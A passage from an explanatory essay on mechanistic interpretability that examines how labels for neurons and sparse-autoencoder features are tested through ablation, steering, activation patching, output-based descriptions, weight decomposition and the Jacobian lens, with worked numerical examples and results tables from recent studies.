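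The second half of Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Machine learning researchers use the name for networks that succeed by exploiting an accidental clue. Boge is concerned with the opposite case, where a network succeeds by finding a real and general pattern for which humans have no concept. His examples come from science, where systems such as AlphaFold2 predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but biologists learn little from them about why proteins fold as they do. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben similarly argues that networks may learn non-human concepts as well as human ones, and that the evidence is against individual units storing either kind.

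A label can score well even when the unit's category has no human name. Suppose again that a unit responds to most of Paris, a little of Vienna and the plots of certain films, and that 40 of its 50 active test passages are about Paris. A judge given the label "Paris" would accept those 40 and reject the 50 random inactive passages, for a score of 0.90. The other ten passages would look like noise, although they are the best evidence that the unit's category isn't Paris. A low score is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that the category has no human name, that the unit has no coherent category, or that the model that wrote the label did a poor job.

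John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people should invent new words for such cases. They trained a language model to respond to new words, including one that controlled the length of its answers and another that controlled their variety. This shows that a person and a model can share a new word, but the researchers had chosen both properties and could describe them in English. Teaching people a word for something only the model had picked out would be harder. We could show them passages that activate the unit and similar passages that don't, then check whether they can predict its activity on new passages. If they can't, the word is no more informative to them than an identifier such as G0034.

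## Labels tested by intervention

A label can match a unit's activity perfectly even if the network does not use the unit. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They recommend intervening on the network instead. They adopt an account of causation on which X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

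Ablation mainly tests the use claim. Steering and patching can also test the role claim, because a label such as "deception" leads us to expect a particular change. Millière and Buckner add that this change shouldn't result simply from pushing the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training.

### Removing a feature without removing the error

SAE features are awkward to ablate because an SAE never copies an activation perfectly. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation (2, 1, 0) from one feature with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and value 2. The copy is (1.6, 1.2, 0), so the error is (0.4, −0.2, 0). To ablate the feature, a researcher could set its value to 0 and pass the SAE's new output, (0, 0, 0), to the next layer. But this would also delete the error, which may contain information that the network uses. If the network's answer changed, she couldn't tell which deletion caused it.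 Even if she left the feature alone, replacing the activation with the SAE's copy might change the network's behavior.

The solution is to change only what the feature contributes:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D contains the decoder's directions. In the example, the edited activation is (2, 1, 0) − 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.4, −0.2, 0), which still includes the error. If the researcher changes no feature, she gets the original activation back. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an edit that preserves the error can still produce an activation that no text would produce.

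### Deleting the feature for a word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tried this kind of deletion on features whose labels are hardly in dispute. They compared each feature's direction with the model's embeddings to find features that stand for a single word, such as "Paris". They then deleted the feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit, the score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. For comparison, they deleted other features that were about equally active.

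Deleting the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Layers whose deletions affected a later layer | Words that roughly kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
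| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

The last column gives the share of words whose rank among the candidates at that layer was no more than double its earlier value. For example, a word that had ranked 10th counts if it fell no lower than 20th.

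Cho and colleagues compared the features with others whose directions resembled an embedding just as closely, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. They needed this comparison because deleting a direction chosen for its similarity to a word might automatically lower that word's score. The effect was often small, however. Only 13 per cent of features for ordinary nouns changed the word's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of features for numbers. A drop of 0.1 lowers the word's odds relative to any other word by about 10 per cent. The test also covers only the word's own score, but a model might use a "Paris" feature mainly to predict "Seine" or "France".

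Deleting a feature lowered the logit more in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope features, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early deletions caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

The results also varied with the SAE. Nearly all words kept their rank when Cho and colleagues deleted LlamaScope features, which suggests that other features could supply the same information. But they used LlamaScope on Llama-based models and the other two SAE families, BatchTopK and GemmaScope, on Gemma models, so the models may explain part of the difference. Comparisons within the Gemma models are better evidence that the SAE matters. For the same words, deleting BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than deleting GemmaScope features did. The two families use different activation functions, but the difference reversed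 when Cho and colleagues varied only the activation function, so they suspect that other parts of the training recipe are responsible. Showing that a model depends on one SAE's "Paris" feature therefore doesn't show that it depends on another SAE's.

### Used units that look unnecessary

Redundancy can make ablation misleading. Suppose a network answers "Paris" whenever the values of two units add up to at least 1, and both units have the value 1. If a researcher ablates the first unit by setting it to 0, the sum is still 1 and the answer stays the same. The same happens if she restores it and ablates the second. If she tested only one unit at a time, she would conclude that the network uses neither, but ablating both would change the answer.

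Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many of a language model's attention heads with little effect on its performance. In other cases, a backup component is inactive until someone ablates the component it can replace. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that an ablation without effect doesn't prove that a unit is irrelevant. Feature splitting adds to the problem, since ablating a model's "Siamese cat" feature may have little effect if its "Persian cat" feature can fill the same role.

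Ablating features in groups can reveal effects that single ablations miss when one feature stands in for another. But a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so researchers have to guess which features to ablate together.

### One feature at five strengths

Researchers commonly check a top-context label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, treat this check as one cell in a grid. The columns are different strengths, and the rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions that change the activation by the same amount.

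They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model that answers questions about itself in a narrow vocabulary of consciousness, existence and meaning. One feature was most active on answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions, so they gave it the label "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each at five strengths:

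| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the feature produced disclaimers, we would expect increasing it to produce more of them, or at least no fewer. Instead, at +500 the model often wrote in a contemplative voice and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000 it repeated itself in the same voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the text on which the feature is normally active, not the effect of moving along its direction.

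The poor quality of the steered text limits this conclusion. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check flagged none of the 96, because it detects only very short answers and a word or character repeated many times in a row. The model's activations also averaged only about 840 in length while it was writing its answers, so +500 may have pushed it well outside its normal range. The feature may still help to produce disclaimers at ordinary strengths, since suppressing it did reduce them, although only slightly at −500.

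A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it, with a label about disclaimers and comparisons with humans, gave a cleaner result. Intervening on it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Most answers therefore contained both "we" and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer. Nearly 89 per cent of the answers at this strength passed the stricter quality check. Nobody would have predicted the "we" voice from "AI self-disclaimer".

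It is unclear how often labels fail in this way, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate it. They screened 50 Qwen features using a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected on inspection, and missed the "AI self-disclaimer" feature. They attribute this to Qwen's text deteriorating at the intervention strengths needed to change its style.

### Three features together

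Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered the disclaimer feature together with two others, which they had labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of the three at −500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three together, the model sometimes kept the form of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+".

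Three pushes at once also move the activation further than one, so a fair comparison needs pushes of similar size. In Qwen, suppressing the three features at −500 moved the activation about as far as suppressing one at −1000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted the answers that contained meaningless codes:

| What they pushed | Size of the push | Answers with codes |
|---|---|---|
| the three features together | about 955 | 7 of 72 |
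| the philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| one of 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| five other sets of three features | about 955 | 0 of 360 |

Pushes of similar size did different kinds of damage. After random pushes, most of the recipes Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked kept their structure and sensible ingredients. The other sets of three features often made the model repeat words but never produced the codes.

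Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features "jointly necessary" for filling a text with meaningful content. That seems too strong for a failure that occurred in 7 of 72 answers and in 4 of 12 recipes. The difference between the three features and the philosophy feature alone is also uncertain, because their confidence intervals overlap slightly. But the experiment shows that testing features one at a time can miss an effect.

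The results from the other two models gave partial support. In Gemma, pushing three features together at +200 broke 58.3 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks, compared with 1.7 per cent for random pushes of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing three features broke 20.8 per cent of answers and suppressing one broke none. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made the one-feature push as large as the three-feature push, it broke 12.5 per cent, so much of the apparent joint effect came from the size of the push. Random pushes of that size broke none.

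All three models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Two of the three SAEs came from versions of the models without chat training, and nobody rated the steered texts by hand. Most of the evidence concerns one behaviour, how models talk about themselves.

### Steering compared with asking

If a feature has the role its label suggests, steering it should be a good way to bring the concept into a model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simpler ones on two Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts for each layer came from existing lists of SAE labels. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

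Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). SAE features were not competitive, and they did worse than a difference between average activations both at steering and at detecting whether a text contained the concept.

Prompting's success doesn't count against any label, since these models were trained to follow instructions. The comparison with averages is more relevant. If steering with a "baseball" feature makes the model mention baseball less reliably than steering with a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another, the label may be wrong, or the feature may be only part of what the model uses.

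In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that the labels were part of the problem. They relabelled features by matching their activity to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. These features came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still fell short of prompting. They normally also discarded features with little influence on the output, but even without this step, the remaining features were surprisingly good at producing the concepts in their labels. This suggests that a carefully tested claim about which inputs activate a feature can be a guide to the feature's effects, though the result applies to a selected group and not to typical SAE features.

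SAEs did poorly in a later comparison too. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test in which researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in each of 32 languages. Using a difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The SAE edit preserved the reconstruction error, so losing that error can't explain the gap. But SAEs were available for only five layers, and the two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the features' quality alone.

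### Patches that open a new route

Even when an intervention has exactly the effect a label predicts, the network may not normally work that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction.

Suppose an activation has two positions. The first is 1 for texts about Paris and −1 for other texts, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every text, but the output equals whatever value it has. A researcher now patches along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from the activation (1, 0) into the activation (−1, 0). The readings along this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so she adds the difference, √2, times the direction:

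(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, although in normal use no information about Paris reaches it, because the second position is always 0. Her patch changes the output by writing information from the first position into the second. Patching either position alone would have left the output at 0, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is 0 in both texts. She might wrongly conclude from this change that the network uses the direction to pass information about Paris to its later layers.

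Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task resembled the earlier one about Juana and Kristi: the model has to complete a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. Previous work had shown that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that a nearby block of neurons contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that block to change the answer when patched. They trained another in the residual stream, which does carry the information. For each direction, they also patched only the part that the next weights can read:

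| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| the whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| the direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| only its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| only its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100 per cent would leave the model with no preference on average. The large effect of one direction in the block is suspicious because replacing the whole block had none. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that does not change the output of later weights. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

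They expect the problem to be common, because blocks of this kind have many directions that the next weights map to zero. In GPT-2 Small, these directions span at least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions. The problem may also explain why researchers can change a fact in a model by editing a part that doesn't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They had helped to develop the method Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions, a method that learns where to make interchange interventions. They object, among other things, that the direction in the block changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, while interventions in their own studies often change far more, such as 85 per cent. They would have concluded from 4.2 per cent that the search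 had found nothing. They also argue that a reduced preference needn't matter. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with such an effect could together change the answer.

The other objection is that the check can reject a correct direction. Makelov and colleagues described a toy network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. If we patch it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the output becomes 5. But the neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When Wu and colleagues patched only the second part, the output was 1.8 instead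 of 5, so the check would count the neuron as an illusion.

The output is 1.8, and the check wrongly rejects the neuron, only because we left (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a standard patch requires, the output is 5 and the neuron passes. But the misleading direction in this toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes too, because its readable part points the same way.

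Wu and colleagues also argue that such a network has more than one correct description, just as there are two ways to read x − x + x as copying x. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network's activations can swap the misleading direction and the correct one, but reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components of the model.

Despite their dispute over the "illusion", both groups located the name's position in the residual stream at the same layer, and Wu and colleagues' direction there changed about 70 per cent of the answers. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to control a model, since a normally inactive route may work just as well. To support a role claim, we also need evidence that the network uses the route when nobody intervenes.

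### The evidence each claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues draw up standards for four kinds of claim about SAE features. The first kind roughly matches the input claim, the third roughly matches the role claim, and none matches the content claim.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | It fits selected texts that activate the feature | It predicts activity on new texts, both active and inactive | It also holds up on near misses and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
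| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | The predictions are well calibrated and carry over to new settings; rival methods had the same supervision; researchers checked for confounding and leaked data |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | It is active alongside other features, or behaviour changes in a test without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Researchers also varied the meaning of the input, controlled for reconstruction error and tested other possible routes |
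| The feature can control a task | A few successful examples | Better results than a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Rival methods had equally careful selection; researchers also measured robustness, side effects and how long the change lasts |

Lamsiyah and colleagues apply these standards to individual claims rather than whole papers. For example, the language experiment is fairly good evidence that a difference between averages can control which language a model writes in, but much weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction to choose its language.

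## Descriptions from outputs and weights

Researchers base most labels on the texts that activate a unit, and test the unit's effects later, if at all. They could instead start by describing what the unit does to the network's output, or what the weights do with its activation. A good enough description of this kind might make concept labels unnecessary.

### Features of the activations

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research argue that methods such as SAEs tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations using only a few features at a time. Some of the features that help it do this reflect patterns in the data that the network's computation may not use.

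For example, let (1, 0) be the direction for deception and (0, 1) the direction for money. If deceptive texts are nearly always about money, most of them give the activation (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild this with a single "financial fraud" feature along (0.71, 0.71), which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate features. But suppose one later component reads only the first number, to control whether the network warns the user, and another reads only the second, to predict currency symbols. The network then handles deception and money separately, although the SAE has merged them. The label "financial fraud" would still do well on a detection test, and ablating the feature would still change the output. A researcher would have to look at what later components read to find out that the network has two units here.

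In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith questions the more basic assumption that a network's computation consists entirely of features, meaning concepts represented as directions, so that a complete list of them would explain it. Networks may well represent some concepts this way, but a system can also follow a rule without representing it. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to a critic, thought it should get its queen out early. No part of the program stored this rule, and the behavior resulted from everything else the program did. A language model might likewise mislead its users regularly without having any unit that could be accurately labeled "deception". Functional descriptions of single units would also miss this tendency.

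In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that work on explainable AI usually explains one aspect of a system at a time, and so fails to show how the system works as a whole. They think safety requires understanding the whole system, and they recommend that researchers uncover a network's functional organisation with the coordinated strategies that life scientists use. For a single unit, we would want to know which parts of the network drive it and which parts use its output.

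### Words that a feature promotes

A language model chooses its next word with the help of a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final activation by these vectors gives the words' logits. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, part of what a feature writes there may reach the unembedding unchanged. One can therefore estimate which words a feature promotes by multiplying its direction by each word's vector. Take the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) again, and let the vectors for "fraud" and "recipe" be (1, 0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 1):

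fraud: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 1.1

recipe: 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 1 = −0.4

The feature should make "fraud" more likely and "recipe" less likely.

In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this calculation to label features automatically. They also tried amplifying a feature while the model runs and recording the words whose scores rise most. In steering tests, both kinds of output-based description captured a feature's effects better than top-context labels did. Descriptions that combined information about inputs and outputs did best on tests of both what activates a feature and what effects it has. The output words also helped the researchers find texts that activated some features previously thought never to activate.

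Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and describe features without using any texts. They point out that a feature has two directions, which may differ. The encoder's direction determines what activates the feature, and the decoder's direction is what the feature writes. They compare the encoder's direction with the model's embeddings to see which input words should activate the feature, and the decoder's direction with the unembedding to see which output words the feature should promote.

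In this study, a feature counts as semantic if it passes three tests on the output side: the ten words it matches best are similar in spelling, they are similar in meaning as measured by the model's own embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on few words. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end.

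In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers recognised a coherent set of words, but hardly any promoted one. After the first third of the network, almost none recognised such a set, and in the last layer more than half promoted one. Gemma 2 doesn't show this separation between layers, probably because it uses the same vectors for input and output words, while Llama doesn't. An output-based label would therefore miss what many early Llama features do, and a label based on input words would miss what the late ones do.

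To test the calculations, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features in each of several layers and measured the change in the logit of each feature's best-matching word. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers. For non-semantic features of the same size that were active at the same place, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic features had large effects, but each measurement came from the text on which the semantic feature was most active, so these effects may not be typical.

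The share of semantic features also depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a reference layer. A feature that doesn't meet them may still be important, because it can affect an attention head's queries or keys without promoting any word itself. Liu and Deng also calculate these effects from the weights and find that they peak in the middle layers, where the share of semantic features in Gemma is lowest.

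However, a large weight doesn't guarantee an effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections that exist only because a network packs many features into few dimensions. If two features' directions overlap, the weights may connect them strongly even though they are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many calculated connections between features went unused across millions of words. Someone who read only the weights would find connections that never take effect, or that slightly harm the model's predictions. So we need data as well as weights to find out what a unit does.

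### Splitting up the weights

Another approach is to give up on activations as the thing to decompose. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights into pieces. Each piece reads an activation h along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u:

output of a piece = (v · h) u

If v is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and u is (0, 0, 3), the activation (2, 1, 0) gives a reading of 2.2, its dot product with v, and the piece writes 2.2 times u, which is (0, 0, 6.6). A weight matrix is a sum of such pieces.

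There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into pieces like this. The method, called VPD, looks for a split in which as few pieces as possible matter at any given word. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must also have little effect on the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure searches for the most damaging ones.

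This requirement means VPD has to count two pieces as important even when their effects cancel. If one piece raises a word's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the logit. The requirement also discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced a single "cat" piece with one for Siamese cats and one for Persian cats, each able to produce the original piece's full effect. On a text about a Siamese cat, the Persian piece would count as unimportant, so turning it on or off should make no difference. But with both pieces on, their combined output would be about twice as large as it should be.

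Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the method used about 10,000, of which 205 on average mattered at any one word. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas two methods that decompose activations produced more units when allowed more.

How well do the pieces reproduce the model? The answer depends on how many of them stay switched on. The last column below shows how far into its training the original model had been equally good:

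| What stays on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| the important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| every piece with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model performs as it did after about a tenth of its training when it keeps only the pieces that count as important, so these pieces evidently leave out a good deal, although the generated text looks similar in most cases. A longer search for damaging combinations also breaks the model completely. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that complete resistance to such searches would be undesirable.

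The most convincing example is a pair of pieces in one attention layer that together direct attention to the words just before the current one. Ablating one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words, while ablating other pieces of the same kind had little effect. The pair acts across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of what it does. A top-context label would have been useless, because each of the two pieces matters at more than 96 per cent of words. "Directs attention to recent words" describes the pair well and, like the account of modular addition, needs no everyday concept.

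Most pieces don't have descriptions of this kind, so a better choice of units doesn't by itself produce better descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one piece as active on "it" and another as active on words about position in time. These labels are still based on contexts, though the contexts are now those in which a piece affects the output. The automatic labels also omit that two of the pieces are mainly active right after the first word of a text.

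### Values and pointers

When a unit's effects vary with context, it may be unclear which effect to put in its description. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, borrow the distinction between values and pointers from programming to explain some of this variation. A value-like feature is tied to a fixed piece of information. For instance, a "Paris" feature might have the same kind of effect whether the text is about capitals or holidays. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever information the context supplies.

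They looked for value-like features by asking a model which country a city is in. For pointer-like features, they used tasks with arbitrary material. In one, the model was given a random series of words, such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", and later had to supply the last word when the rest of the series was repeated. In another, it had to apply rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin". Another task, translation, combined the two kinds because it required both following a format and using knowledge of the words.

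Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. If a feature worked like a single steering direction, the changes would point the same way every time. Such consistency was rare in all three types of SAE they tested. The effects of value-like features more often followed a pattern, but the pattern usually involved several directions. Pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects.

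We should expect a feature that helps with copying to affect different words in different contexts. Suppose that removing it lowers the logit of "enlarged" by 2 in one context and the logit of "apple" by 2 in another. As changes to the two logits, these effects are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which are orthogonal. But in both contexts, removing the feature lowers the logit of the word to be copied by 2. The feature's role is constant, and it looks inconsistent only when described by a list of promoted words. Output-based labels like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues produce would therefore suit value-like features much better than pointer-like ones.

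The two groups may not represent the distinction well, because Hoang and colleagues selected them in different ways. They chose value-like features by searching for a set that could change the model's answer about a country, which gave 2,828 to 12,900 features per SAE. They chose pointer-like features by their repeated activity during a task, which gave 4 to 78. Some of the thousands of value-like features presumably have little to do with countries. All the results also come from one layer of one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

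### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method developed by Anthropic researchers that deals with changing contexts by averaging over them. The J-lens finds a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. On average, moving an activation a small step along the direction for "France" raises the logit of "France", for the next word or a later one, more than a step of the same size in any other direction.

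To find these directions at some layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number of the activation would change each number in the model's final activation. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in a thousand texts and multiply by the unembedding:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word directions = rows of W_U J

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h_final is the final activation at the same or a later word, and W_U is the unembedding. Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. For example, if the logit of "France" changes at rates of (1, 2) in one text and (1, −2) in another, the average is (1, 0), which keeps only the consistent effect. The logit lens, an older method, omits J and uses W_U alone, as in the calculation with "fraud" and "recipe" above. The two methods agree in the last layers, but the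 J-lens gives readable results earlier in the network.

The researchers read an activation by measuring it along each word's direction and ranking the words by the results. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The swap test checks whether the model uses such a word. The researchers measure how much of the activation lies along each of two word directions, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the directions for "France" and "China" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, 3, 2). Real word directions aren't at right angles, so the calculation also corrects for their overlap. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

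They did the same with "France" and "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. Identical swaps in the middle layers made the model give the capital, the language and the continent of China. In another prompt, the model had to infer China without seeing its name, and the researchers exchanged it for France. The results over many prompts were more mixed:

| Test | Swaps that made the matching answer the top one |
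|---|---|
| 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| the same questions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers | 76 of 192 |
| the same kinds of question, with swaps of double strength | 101 of 192 |

Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They usually failed when the original word had been weakly present along its direction.

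These results count against the label "'China' comes next" for the "China" direction, even though the J-lens defines that direction by its tendency to make the model write "China". A direction that only made the word more likely would not make the model name China's capital. The direction must also supply something that the model uses to look up facts about the country.

Swaps of the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word before it has computed the answer. If swapping the animals instead changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", then swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same layers.

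The researchers also tested whether word directions affect the answer more than other directions that could carry the same information. They built a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers.

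Whether the model uses a word direction also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish or another language and swapped the name of the language for that of a different one. With one Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were as follows:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
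| continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| say whether the passage switches language | yes | yes |

The last task included an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" ranked high in all four tasks, but the model depended on it only in the first two. Seven other passages gave similar results. The label "Spanish" is therefore about equally good as an input claim in all four tasks, but as a role claim it holds for naming the language and fails for writing in it. This supports Harding's view that one should attribute a representation relative to a task.

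The J-lens leaves much of the network undescribed. It covers only words that are single items in the vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. The word directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. The lens also ranks the vocabulary for every activation, so the list will begin with a word even if a unit's category has no human name.

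### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to learned features largely because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In late 2026, several studies challenged that judgement. Nick Cammarata, who helped describe the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes such neurons mainly to faults in the network's architecture and to weak tools. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he found that at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

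Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single meaning. One neuron began by detecting "iy" and came to detect "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the letters "iy". He calls the essay informal and the audits preliminary, and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The last point is important because "do it yourself" looks unrelated to "iy" unless we know the neuron's history.

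In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This model sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and grouped its strong activations by these connections, treating each group as a function. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

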